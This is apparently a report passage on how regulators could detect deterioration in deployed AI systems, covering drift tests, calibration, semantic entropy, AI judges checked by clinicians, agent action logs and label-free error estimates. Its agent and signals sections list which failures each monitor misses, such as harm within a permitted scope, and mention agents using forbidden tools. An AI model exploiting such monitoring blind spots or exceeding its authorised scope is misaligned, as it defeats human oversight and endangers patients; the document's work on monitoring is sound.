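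Statistical tests for change look at a whole batch of cases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of scores below each level in two sets and finds the largest difference. Suppose 30% of a site's scans scored below 0.1 in a reference week and 38% do this week, and the difference is smaller at every other level. With 1,000 scans in each week, a gap of more than about six points arises by chance in fewer than one comparison in twenty, so the eight-point gap would count as a change. The same test works on an input, such as image brightness or patient age.

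Tests on outputs need very little access. A hospital can count how often a sealed product labels a scan "suspicious", and such a count would have caught the mammography upgrade described earlier. But it would miss errors that cancel out. If the hospital classifier began to overlook 15 more tumours a week at one site and to mark 15 more healthy patients as suspicious, its errors would rise from 50 to 80, but the share of suspicious scans would not change. Tests on inputs or outputs also cannot detect when a new medical guideline changes the right answer for the same scan.

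### How often staff override the system

An override occurs when a doctor rejects the system's answer. If the software logs overrides, their rate is easy to compute and, unlike the system's confidence, reflects a human opinion of the answer. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes recording each override with the question, the system's recommendation and its reasons, in a standard format that institutions could compare. The proposal applies only where accountable people review the outputs and the software can detect their overrides.

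But an override rate depends on the staff as much as on the system. Suppose doctors at one site catch half of the classifier's errors and never reject a right answer. If errors rise from 50 to 80 a week, overrides rise from 25 to 40. But if the doctors also get busier and catch only 30% of errors, overrides fall to 24 even though the classifier has got worse. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti et al., 2026) cites a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. Doctors who have already seen the system's answer are therefore a poor check on it, and the experts in the hospital example should read their 100 weekly scans without seeing the classifier's answers.

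### Does uncertainty rise when errors do?

Researchers test this by changing the inputs of a system for which they have the right answers. Most report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into $B$ groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weight it by the group's size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

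Suppose the hospital classifier reads 1,000 scans. On 800 of them, its average confidence is 99% and its accuracy is 98%. On the other 200, its average confidence is 87% and its accuracy is 83%. Its overall accuracy is 95%, and its ECE is $0.8(0.01)+0.2(0.04)=0.016$, or 1.6 percentage points.

In the first large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers for images, text and advertising clicks, and distorted the images in 16 ways at five strengths. Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates declined together under every method. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on undistorted images, but its calibration error grew considerably as the distortion increased, and on the advertising data it made the probabilities worse. Ensembles did best overall, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of one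 with fifty. Most methods still gave confident answers when networks trained on handwritten digits were shown images that were not digits.

Artificial distortions may not resemble what happens in a hospital, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used natural changes in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical: breast density on mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays, retinal photographs, and tissue slides with different stains. Ensembles were again better calibrated than single models. Classifiers that started from a foundation model (a large network already trained on broad data) were also better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

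Roschewitz and colleagues added pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the cases used for calibration, at about a tenth of their number. This improved the calibration of single models after a shift, even for medical images. On several tasks, however, it worsened calibration on ordinary data, and for ensembles the added pictures often did harm even after a shift. A provider that tunes confidence to hold up under drift may therefore make it less accurate in the normal weeks that serve as the trigger's baseline.

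Lehmann and colleagues found less encouraging results. They attached simple classifiers to 16 pre-trained networks and added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to satellite images at five strengths. Under cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34% at the middle strength and 15% at the highest. At the highest strength, the networks' calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and nearly all of this error was overconfidence. Temperature scaling and ensembles could not make up for it, and letting the systems abstain when confidence was low did not help with confident wrong answers. Using a Gaussian process as the last layer roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

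They also tested whether the network with the best calibration on clear images kept its lead under cloud. The rank correlation between calibration on clear images and calibration under medium cloud was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. If this holds more widely, a regulator cannot use calibration at approval to choose the product whose confidence will be most reliable after conditions change. The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* similarly calls calibration on familiar data a weak predictor of behaviour under shift. It also attributes much of the apparent advantage of ensembles to the additional computation they use.

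In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), an ensemble was the best of four methods for classifying small photographs, but under the strongest distortions its accuracy was 57.5% and its calibration error was 0.206. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (October 2026) presents a new training method that had a lower calibration error than most competitors at every strength of distortion on two similar collections of photographs. This improvement does not establish that the remaining error is small enough for a regulatory trigger.

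The hospital regulator has to distinguish a 5% error rate from an 8% one. Confidence can be off by twenty points after a severe change, which is too inaccurate for that purpose, and any error-rate estimate based on confidence has the same problem. But most of these experiments damaged the images far more than a typical software upgrade would. Motion blur, the mildest of the satellite tests, left 13 of the 16 networks with a calibration error below 0.2 at medium strength. The evidence that confidence is unreliable after a large drop in accuracy is stronger than the evidence about how it changes after a small one.

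### Signals for language models

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and a twenty-token answer with a probability of 0.95 for every token both have a product of about 0.36. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is a fairer comparison, at 0.71 for the short answer and 0.95 for the long one.

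Token probabilities require no extra computation when the provider makes them available, but providers often do not. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested only models with openly published weights because closed models do not supply the full probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests running the finished answer through a separate open model and using that model's probabilities instead. The result then depends on how improbable the text is under a model that did not write it.

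A model may spread its probability over phrases that mean the same thing, such as "in three months", "after 12 weeks" and "in a quarter of a year", which makes each phrase look uncertain. Semantic entropy removes this effect. The monitor asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes entropy over the groups. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) describes the standard version, in which two answers are grouped together if a second, smaller model judges that each implies the other. Other versions use degrees of similarity instead of a yes-or-no judgment.

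Suppose a hospital assistant is asked ten times when a patient needs the next scan. Six answers mean three months, three mean six months and one means a year. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.90$$

If all ten answers meant three months, it would be zero however differently they were worded. If all ten disagreed, it would be 2.30.

The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works on closed models. It requires generating ten answers where the user needed one, plus up to 45 pairwise comparisons in each direction. A monitor could apply it to a random sample of questions to save money. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes probes that take less computation but need access to the model's internal state.

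Semantic entropy cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If a model has learned an outdated guideline and repeats it in all ten answers, the entropy is zero. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* describes the method as catching a subset of hallucinations (fluent but false statements). In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) also report that semantic entropy is ineffective in some situations. They propose using the model's raw scores from before the softmax, and report significantly better detection on several benchmarks. Those scores, too, are available only to someone with access to the model.

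The simplest signal is the model's own statement of its confidence, in words or as a percentage. This works with any model and adds one line to the answer. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, citing tests from 2023 and 2024, report that large language models often express similarly high confidence in right and wrong answers. A weekly average of stated confidence would hardly change when errors increased. Newer models may do better, but a regulator would want evidence of that on the task in question.

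### Why a long answer has no single error rate

A classifier's errors on scans can be counted because each scan is either suspicious or not. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a language model answers a medical question with a paragraph, and there is no single correct paragraph to compare it with. The model's error rate therefore depends on the unit used to count errors.

If 100 AI-written clinical notes each contain 20 factual claims, and 40 of the 2,000 claims are wrong, the error rate is 2% per claim. The share of notes with an error is 8% if the errors fall in 8 notes, and 40% if each is in a different note. A rule with an 8% threshold would not be triggered if it counted wrong claims. If it counted notes with errors, the threshold would be just reached in the first case and far exceeded in the second. Under either rule, a misspelt street name counts the same as a wrong dose.

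Omissions are harder still, because there is no claim to mark as wrong. In an example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, a note leaves out that the doctor told the patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returned. Competent doctors also disagree about whether a note is complete enough. The same article cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

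A monitor can compute uncertainty separately for each claim in an answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) generates 25 further answers to the same prompt and checks whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it. The score is the entropy over those three groups. If 20 answers support the claim, 3 do not address it and 2 contradict it, the score is 0.64. If none of the 25 answers addresses the claim, the score is zero, the same as if all 25 support it, so a monitor would have to look at the groups as well as the entropy. The method also cannot test facts missing from the original answer, because it checks only the claims that answer makes.

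A regulator therefore has to choose specific failures to count, such as "the note omits an emergency instruction" or "the note contains a wrong dose". Each failure can have its own rate and threshold.

### Disagreement between an AI judge and clinicians

One vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week, so clinicians cannot read them all. Companies increasingly use an AI judge, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose having clinicians review randomly chosen notes and tracking how often they disagree with the judge, instead of tracking the average grade, which would be the obvious signal.

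A judge may not detect the failure that matters. In one cited study, judges with eight designs did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with one fact removed, though they were good at spotting added or altered content. In an evaluation of a system for children's medicine, judges limited to pass or fail passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. If a note-writing system began to drop emergency instructions, the judge's grades might not change, but clinicians would find the omissions and disagree with the judge more often.

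Clinicians might review 100 random notes a week without seeing the judge's verdict. If they usually disagree with the judge on 8 notes, a rise to 15 would suggest that something has changed. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest using cumulative-sum charts, which add up small departures over time, to decide when a rise is more than chance.

The rise could mean that the note-writing system got worse, the judge changed, or the patients are different. To check the judge, the monitor reruns it on a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already graded. If the verdicts differ from last time, the judge has changed. This can happen unintentionally, for example when a vendor updates the underlying model. Even small changes can have large effects. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, rewording only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to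 79.0%.

A high overall agreement rate can hide missed failures. In one of the article's constructed examples, clinicians consider 5 of 100 notes unsafe and the judge passes all 100. The judge agrees with the clinicians on 95% of the notes but misses every unsafe one. The monitor should therefore count missed failures separately from false warnings. It should also include cases where the first clinician and the judge agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

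The proposal mostly requires clinicians' time, in a comparable amount to the expert checks in the hospital example. No one has trialled it. Abou Mrad and colleagues say its requirements need tests of feasibility and benefit, and note that 19 of their 66 references are preprints. Still, it has an advantage over the other language-model signals because it uses fresh human judgement every week.

Tempest-Walters would rely more heavily on the judge, which would score every output on whether it follows the applicable policy and whether evidence supports its reasons. Separate scores are sensible because the two diverged in 51% of the outputs in a small first application. The judge also gave the same scores in two runs, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. Tempest-Walters acknowledges that using one opaque model to assess another is circular.

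### Signals for agents

An agent is a language model that uses software tools to take actions such as searching records, sending messages or changing files, often over dozens of steps. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) lists ways this differs from answering a question. An agent may act before it has resolved an ambiguity, carry an early error through every later step, or do something hard to reverse.

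An agent's uncertainty at each step is a weak guide to whether the whole run will succeed. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps per run and 1% of its steps contain an error. The share of runs with an error could be anywhere from 1%, if the affected runs go wrong at every step, to 20%, if no run has more than one error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that errors cluster because each step builds on the agent's earlier output, and that good calibration at each step therefore gives limited information about whether the run will succeed.

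Timing is also a problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* argues that a confidence estimate at the final step comes too late to stop the agent. But *Last Step Matters*, which uses two sets of difficult questions, one requiring persistent web browsing, concludes that uncertainty early in a long run cannot predict failure. These findings suggest that uncertainty is of little use as an early warning within a single run, though it may still help in comparing this month's runs with last month's.

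Logs of the agent's actions are more promising, and collecting them requires no access to the model. The most direct signal is an action outside the authorised scope. The operator lists the tools, records and destinations that the agent may use, and software compares every action with the list. The software should count blocked attempts as well as completed actions. A single completed violation can be serious, so this signal can justify an alarm without calculating rates. It misses harm within the authorised scope, such as when an agent that is allowed to reschedule appointments reschedules the wrong patient's appointment.

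Another signal is repeated failure, where the agent keeps trying the same thing or takes steps that don't advance the task. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found that two common measures, the probability of the generated text and the model's stated confidence, predicted failure in long tasks poorly. At the step it identified as riskiest in each failed run, the average score was 0.981 for repetition and 0.883 for stagnation. Setting a threshold would also require the scores from successful runs. Repetition also occurs when an agent retries a slow server, and it may not occur when an agent confidently completes the wrong task.

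Finally, a monitor can look for unusual sequences of actions. It counts how often each type of action follows another in the logs of normal runs, then flags new runs that contain rare combinations. A scheduling agent that usually opens one record and then sends one letter would stand out if it opened hundreds of records and sent nothing, even though it was allowed to open each of them. New but legitimate tasks also stand out, so someone needs to review the run before any penalty follows.

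### Matching signals to failures

For the hospital classifier, the random sample of expert checks is the best basis for a trigger because only it measures the error rate. The signals that are easier to collect can show where to check more scans, and a sudden change in the share of "suspicious" answers is a good candidate because detecting it requires no access to the model. For language models and agents, the choice starts with the failure the regulator most wants to catch.

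| Signal | Access needed | Cost | Failures it can reveal | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample with expert checks | Cases and answers | High | Any rise in the kinds of error that experts can recognise | Small rises at one site in a single week |
| Top-class confidence, entropy | Output probabilities | Very low | More borderline or unclear cases | Confident errors |
| Ensemble disagreement | Model and training | High | Inputs unlike the training data | Errors that all the networks share |
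| Conformal set size | Output probabilities and a reference set | Low | More cases with several plausible answers | Confident errors |
| Abstention rate | System log | Very low | More low-confidence cases | Confident errors |
| Distance from training data | Internal numbers and stored training data | Moderate | New scanners or new groups of patients | Harmful changes that barely move the internal numbers |
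| Tests on inputs or outputs | Inputs, or answers alone | Low | Sudden changes in patients, equipment or answers | Errors that cancel out; a changed right answer |
| Staff overrides | System log | Very low | Errors obvious to the user | Errors that staff accept |
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities, or a second model | Low | Hesitation over particular words | Fluent, confident falsehoods |
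| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | Moderate to high | Answers that change from one attempt to the next | The same mistake every time; omissions |
| Stated confidence | Text of the answer | Very low | Doubt that the model expresses | Errors stated with high confidence |
| Judge–clinician disagreement | Outputs, source records and clinicians | High | Failures that the judge overlooks, including omissions; changes in the judge | Errors that judge and clinicians both overlook |
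| Actions outside the scope | Full log of actions | Low | Use of forbidden tools, records or destinations | Harm within the permitted scope |
| Repeated failed attempts | Full log of actions | Low | Agents that are stuck | Wrong tasks completed smoothly |
| Unusual sequences of actions | Full log of actions and past runs | Moderate | New patterns made up of permitted actions | Harm that follows a familiar pattern |

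## Estimating error when the right answers are missing

Many deployed systems have no random expert checks like those in the hospital example, so researchers have tried to estimate error from unlabelled cases, using a system's confidence or the disagreement among several models. These estimates cost little and cover every case. But each depends on an assumption about how the data have changed, and unlabelled cases alone cannot show whether that assumption is true.

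### Late, costly and hidden outcomes

In card fraud detection, as in breast cancer screening, the right answer arrives too late for a trigger. A bank usually learns that a payment was fraudulent when the customer complains, days or weeks afterwards. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this interval the blind period and reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. If the 40 hospitals had to wait a year to learn which scans the classifier got wrong, a rise in its error rate from 5% to 8% would produce 62,400 additional errors before anyone could see the first week's increase.

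*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tests how much delayed labels matter by simulating a classifier that handles 300 cases a day. A monitor raises an alarm when precision (the share of positive answers that are right) falls more than 5% below its baseline. The alarm comes soon after performance starts to fall if labels are immediate, but never comes within the simulated period if they are delayed by months or years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes. Tests on the inputs could not replace the labels, because they gave occasional alerts even before the drift began and the alerts were unrelated to its size.

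Labels also cost money. To check all 40,000 weekly scans, the network would need about 90 full-time experts.

Acting on a prediction can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 700 of 1,000 loan applicants will repay and 300 will default. The bank lends to the 700, and 35 of them default, so the error rate among borrowers is 5%. The bank never learns whether the other 300 would have repaid. The model's error rate over all applicants could be anywhere from 3.5%, if all 300 would have defaulted, to 33.5%, if all 300 would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states more generally that, without further assumptions, the data do not determine the average loss over all applicants.

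Analysts usually also assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as accepted applicants with the same recorded details. They can then fit a model to the borrowers and use it to estimate the missing outcomes. The assumption fails if a loan officer refused people because of something that never entered the records, such as an evasive answer in an interview. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for this case. There may also be no borrowers comparable to some of the refused applicants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if people find certain cases easy to reject, those cases never appear in the labelled data, and any estimate for them is an extrapolation.

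Treatment can also hide an outcome. If a model predicts that a patient will die within two weeks and doctors respond with intensive care, the patient's survival does not show that the prediction was wrong. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes can be observed. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain, and for the others it uses experts' judgments of what would probably have happened. The experts can be wrong, but leaving those patients out would bias the error estimate.

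Diagnostic medicine has long called the same problem verification bias, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains in a study of heart traces (ECGs). A patient whose ECG looks normal may get a definitive test only if something else worries the doctor. Among patients with normal-looking ECGs, disease is therefore more common in those who were tested than in those who weren't, so a model's accuracy on tested patients is a poor guide to its accuracy on all patients.

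Hospital records can make this worse. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes data in which every untested patient counts as healthy. Suppose one site biopsies only the patients the scan classifier marks "suspicious". If the classifier's 50 weekly errors there are 30 healthy patients marked "suspicious" and 20 missed tumours, the records would show only the 30, or 3%. If the missed tumours rose from 20 to 50, the true error rate would reach 8%, but the recorded rate would stay at 3%.

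Some hospitals can derive a substitute for ground truth from documents they already produce. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system by Coombs and colleagues in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and a program compares them with the imaging AI's answers. Administrators then inspect the discrepancies. The extracted diagnoses also contain errors, and reviewing only discrepancies will miss cases where the report and the AI are both wrong.

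### Why no method works for every kind of drift

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating accuracy without labels requires assumptions. Let $x$ be an input and $y$ its right answer. Suppose an analyst knows exactly how often each pair of $x$ and $y$ occurs in the original data, and how often each $x$ occurs in the new data. The analyst can then determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if the assumptions about the drift leave just one possibility for $p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)$, the chance of each right answer given the input. So no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of drift.

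A simplified version of the hospital example shows why. Suppose scans differ only in whether they contain a shadow, and the classifier marks every scan with a shadow as "suspicious". At approval, 100 of 1,000 patients were ill. A shadow appeared on 95% of the ill patients' scans and 5% of the healthy patients' scans, so the classifier made 50 errors. Later, 320 of 1,000 scans have a shadow, up from 140 at approval. There are at least two possible explanations for the increase.

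In World A, illness has become more common, and 300 patients are now ill. Shadows still appear on 95% of ill patients' scans and 5% of healthy patients' scans. In World B, the hospital now receives patients who have shadows more often, for all sorts of reasons, but patients with a shadow are ill exactly as often as they were at approval.

| | At approval | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a shadow, marked "suspicious" | 140 | 320 | 320 |
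| Healthy patients among them (errors) | 45 | 35 | 103 |
| Scans without a shadow, marked "normal" | 860 | 680 | 680 |
| Ill patients among them (errors) | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Error rate | 5% | 5% | 10.7% |

The scans and the classifier's answers are the same in both worlds, so any calculation that uses only these must give the same result. Yet the regulator has no reason to act in World A, while the error rate in World B is well above 8%.

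If the analyst knows which world it is, the calculation is easy. World B is an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the meaning of each input does not. The analyst takes the old error rate for each type of scan and weights it by how common that type is now:

$$0.32\times\frac{45}{140}+0.68\times\frac{5}{860}=0.107$$

World A is an example of label shift, in which the right answers change in frequency but ill patients' scans look as they did before, and so do healthy patients' scans. Here the analyst weights the old error rates for ill and healthy patients, which were both 5%:

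$$0.30\times0.05+0.70\times0.05=0.05$$

Each formula is correct only for its own kind of shift. Garg and colleagues use the same two kinds in their example. Both are mild cases, because something stays fixed in each. If a new medical guideline changes the right answer for some scans, neither formula applies.

Solozobov ran an experiment on about 590,000 card transactions, adding artificial drift and withholding the labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free signals detected every case in which the inputs changed but, as the theory predicts, none in which only the relation between inputs and fraud changed. Fraudsters have a reason to produce that second kind of change, since a fraud that looks statistically like an ordinary purchase is more likely to succeed.

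The proof still allows for estimates that work under a stated assumption. A provider who submits one should say what kind of drift it assumes, and a regulator should look outside the data for evidence of that drift. For example, a flu epidemic makes label shift more plausible, and a new referral contract with a clinic for older patients makes covariate shift more plausible. Dolin and colleagues propose monitoring with separate tests for changes in the patients and changes in the AI's performance, the second of which need labels.

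### Estimating error from confidence

The most common label-free estimates use top-class confidence, the probability that a classifier assigns to its chosen answer. Suppose the hospital classifier had 95% accuracy and 97% average confidence on the reference set at approval, and its average confidence at one site this week is 94%.

**Average confidence** uses the classifier's mean confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. If confidence averages 94%, the estimated accuracy is 94% and the estimated error is 6%. This would be right for a perfectly calibrated classifier, but the hospital classifier was already two points overconfident at approval.

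**Difference of confidences** uses only the change. Confidence has dropped by three points, so the method adds three points to the old error rate:

$$\text{estimated error}=5\%+(97\%-94\%)=8\%$$

The two points of overconfidence cancel out if the model is still overconfident by two points on the new data. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) proposed this method, along with a version that uses distorted images with known answers to estimate how many points accuracy usually changes for each point of change in confidence.

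**Average thresholded confidence**, which Garg and colleagues proposed, counts low scores instead of averaging all of them:

1. The provider runs the classifier on 1,000 validation scans, which are reference cases that it did not train on. The classifier gets 50 wrong, or 5%.
2. The provider sorts the scans by confidence and chooses the cut-off below which 5% of the scores fall. Suppose this is 0.62.
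3. The hospital counts how many of this week's 1,000 scans score below 0.62. If 90 do, the estimated error is 9%.

The method requires only that the number of validation scans below the cut-off equal the number the classifier got wrong. Both numbers are 50 here, but they need not count the same scans. The method assumes that the two numbers will still match after the data change. Temperature scaling does not change the estimate for a classifier with two possible answers, because it keeps the scans in the same order of confidence.

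Different methods have thus produced error estimates of 6%, 8% and 9% for the same week at the same site. With a threshold of 8%, the method used would determine whether there is an alarm.

Guillory and colleagues compared average confidence and difference of confidences on 12 types of neural network that sort photographs into categories. They tested six changes that came from how people had collected the new images, such as using drawings instead of photographs. Average confidence was off from the true accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on average. Difference of confidences was off by 7.2 points in its simple form and 5.0 points in the version that learns from distorted images. Assuming that accuracy had not changed would have been off by 23 points.

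In the same experiments, methods based on the distance between old and new images predicted accuracy well on artificially distorted images, and one did as well as difference of confidences. On natural changes, none of the distance methods did better than plain average confidence. So if a provider validates an estimate only with artificial blur and noise, the regulator learns little about how accurate that estimate will be with a new scanner.

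Garg and colleagues then compared all three methods on a wider range of data, after temperature scaling. The numbers are average misses in percentage points:

| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Photographs, natural changes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
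| Objects of familiar subtypes | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects of subtypes absent from training | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

Average thresholded confidence did best in every row, but the last row matters most for a regulator. In that test, the classifier was trained on some subtypes of a category and tested on others, much as a scan classifier might be given a type of tumour missing from its training data. An estimate that is off by 18 points can't distinguish 5% from 8%. Even the 2.7-point miss on satellite images is almost as large as the gap between the hospital's baseline and its threshold.

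*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) proposes counting every input that lies far from the training data as an error, then applying a confidence method to the rest. If 40 of a site's 1,000 scans are too far away, and 48 of the other 960 score below the confidence cut-off, the estimated error is 8.8%. This prevents confident answers on unfamiliar scans from being counted as correct. But it overstates the error whenever a classifier is accurate on unfamiliar patients, as the Ontario X-ray classifier was in the first wave of COVID-19.

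All of these methods fail if errors increase and confidence stays the same. Suppose a site installs a new scanner that hides some small tumours and, in other patients, creates marks that look like tumours. The true error rate rises to 12%, or 120 wrong answers a week, but the scores have the same distribution as before, so all three estimates are the same as at approval. Average thresholded confidence gives an estimate of 5%, because 5% of the scores still fall below 0.62. Average confidence is still 97%, so the other two methods give estimates of 3% and 5%.

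Garg and colleagues found a milder failure in a mathematical model of their own method. The model's classifier uses one feature that determines the answer and another that is only correlated with it. The method estimates accuracy correctly when only the second feature becomes less reliable, but it can overestimate accuracy when the first feature covers a narrower range in the new data than in the old.

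An adversary can make these estimates much less accurate. Guillory and colleagues also tested both methods on unaltered photographs that other researchers had selected because classifiers got them wrong. The estimate from average confidence was off from the true accuracy by 48 points, and the estimate from difference of confidences was off by 39.

Companies already use such estimates. NannyML, an open-source monitoring tool, computes expected accuracy from a classifier's calibrated probabilities. Solozobov objects that this is circular, because the probabilities lose their calibration when the relation between inputs and right answers changes. The estimated accuracy is then usually too high, just when a regulator most needs an accurate figure.

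### Detecting deterioration from disagreement

Disagreement between models can also provide an estimate of error. The simplest version runs two networks on new cases and uses the share on which they disagree as the estimated error. If they disagree on 70 of 1,000 scans, the estimate is 7%. In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, this method was off by 6.2 percentage points on the natural changes to photographs and by 17.9 on the product reviews, where average confidence was off by only 2.4.

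*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which raises an alarm when a classifier has probably got worse. This is easier than estimating how much worse it has got, which D3M does not do. The method has three steps.

1. **Train.** The provider gives the classifier a last layer that holds a range of plausible values for its outputs instead of single values. Drawing from that range produces many slightly different versions of the classifier, and the average over them gives the official answer.
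2. **Calibrate.** The provider takes a batch of familiar cases, say 50, and counts how often each version's answers differ from the official ones. It records the highest disagreement rate among the versions. After many batches, it has a record of how high this maximum normally gets.
3. **Deploy.** The hospital computes the same maximum for 50 new cases. If it exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded values, the hospital has an alarm.

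Like disagreement within an ensemble, this maximum should rise on unfamiliar scans. If it is usually below 12% on familiar batches and reaches 20% on a new one, the new batch probably contains scans for which the classifier's training does not determine the answer. The hospital needs neither labels nor the original training data, which may contain private records. But the provider has to build in the special last layer from the start, so a hospital can't add D3M to a finished product.

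The most important condition of the mathematical guarantee is that the rule linking scans to right answers stays the same, so the guarantee does not cover a new guideline or a scanner that fails to show tumours. The proof also assumes a limited change in the inputs and a large enough gap in disagreement. It applies to an ideal version of D3M that searches every model that fits the training data well, while the real version samples only some of them. Nguyen and colleagues also note that the method can fail however many cases it gets. If the original classifier is poorly trained, other good models may disagree with it at least as much on familiar data as on new data. The chance of detecting harm is then of the same order as the chance of a false alarm.

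D3M was tested on three public datasets on which a classifier was known to have got worse, with the alarm rate on unchanged data limited to 10%. The table gives the share of tests in which D3M detected the deterioration.

| Data | Source of the change | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | Different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Small photographs | A new collection made in nearly the same way | 40% | 45% | 74% |
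| Tissue slides | Different hospitals and stains | 89% | 93% | 99% |

On the tissue slides, 50 unlabelled cases were almost always enough to detect deterioration. Results on the heart disease data were much less stable. The detection rate at 50 cases had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, so one provider's D3M monitor might work well while another's, built the same way, might miss most failures. An older method, Detectron, detected 82% of the deteriorations in the heart data and 83% in the photographs at 50 cases, but it needs the training data and must retrain a model during monitoring. Both methods detected all the deteriorations with larger batches, which is encouraging for a hospital that has 1,000 scans a week.

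Nguyen and colleagues also used records from general internal medicine wards to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures with increasing shares of patients from other age groups. Its accuracy fell clearly, and D3M and the comparison methods all detected the change. The test on later years matters more for a regulator because it shows that D3M can raise few alarms when drift does no harm.

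A D3M alarm still does not mean that a site has reached the regulator's 8% threshold. The method counts any increase in error as deterioration, so an alarm at a site with 6% error would be correct by that definition but a false alarm for the regulator. D3M is better suited to deciding where experts should check more scans.

### Correcting the estimate with a few labels

A small number of expert checks can correct an unreliable estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a few trustworthy judgements with many less trustworthy ones from an automatic grader. For the hospital, the grader might be a second model that rereads each scan, or a program that compares the classifier's answers with radiology reports.

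Suppose the grader goes through all 1,000 of a site's weekly scans and concludes that the classifier got 6% wrong. Experts check 100 of these scans, chosen at random. Among the 100, the grader found 5 errors and the experts find 8. The grader has missed three percentage points of error on the scans where the hospital can compare them, so the hospital adds three points to the overall figure:

$$\text{corrected error}=6\%-(5\%-8\%)=9\%$$

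In general, let $f_i$ be 1 if the grader considers answer $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_i$ be the experts' verdict in the same form. With $N$ graded cases and $n$ checked cases, the estimate is

$$\hat{e}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j-Y_j)$$

where the second sum covers only the checked cases. The grader can be biased, since the second term measures its bias and removes it. Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about how good the grader is, only that nobody trained or adjusted it on the checked cases.

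The estimate has a sampling error, because another 100 scans would have given a somewhat different correction. The 95% interval is

$$\hat{e}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the differences between grader and experts, and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the grader's verdicts. Suppose the grader's 5 errors are all among the experts' 8. The two then differ on three scans out of 100, and the variance of the differences is $0.03-0.03^2=0.0291$. The variance of the grader's verdicts is $0.06\times0.94=0.0564$. The margin is

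$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0291}{100}+\frac{0.0564}{1000}}=0.037$$

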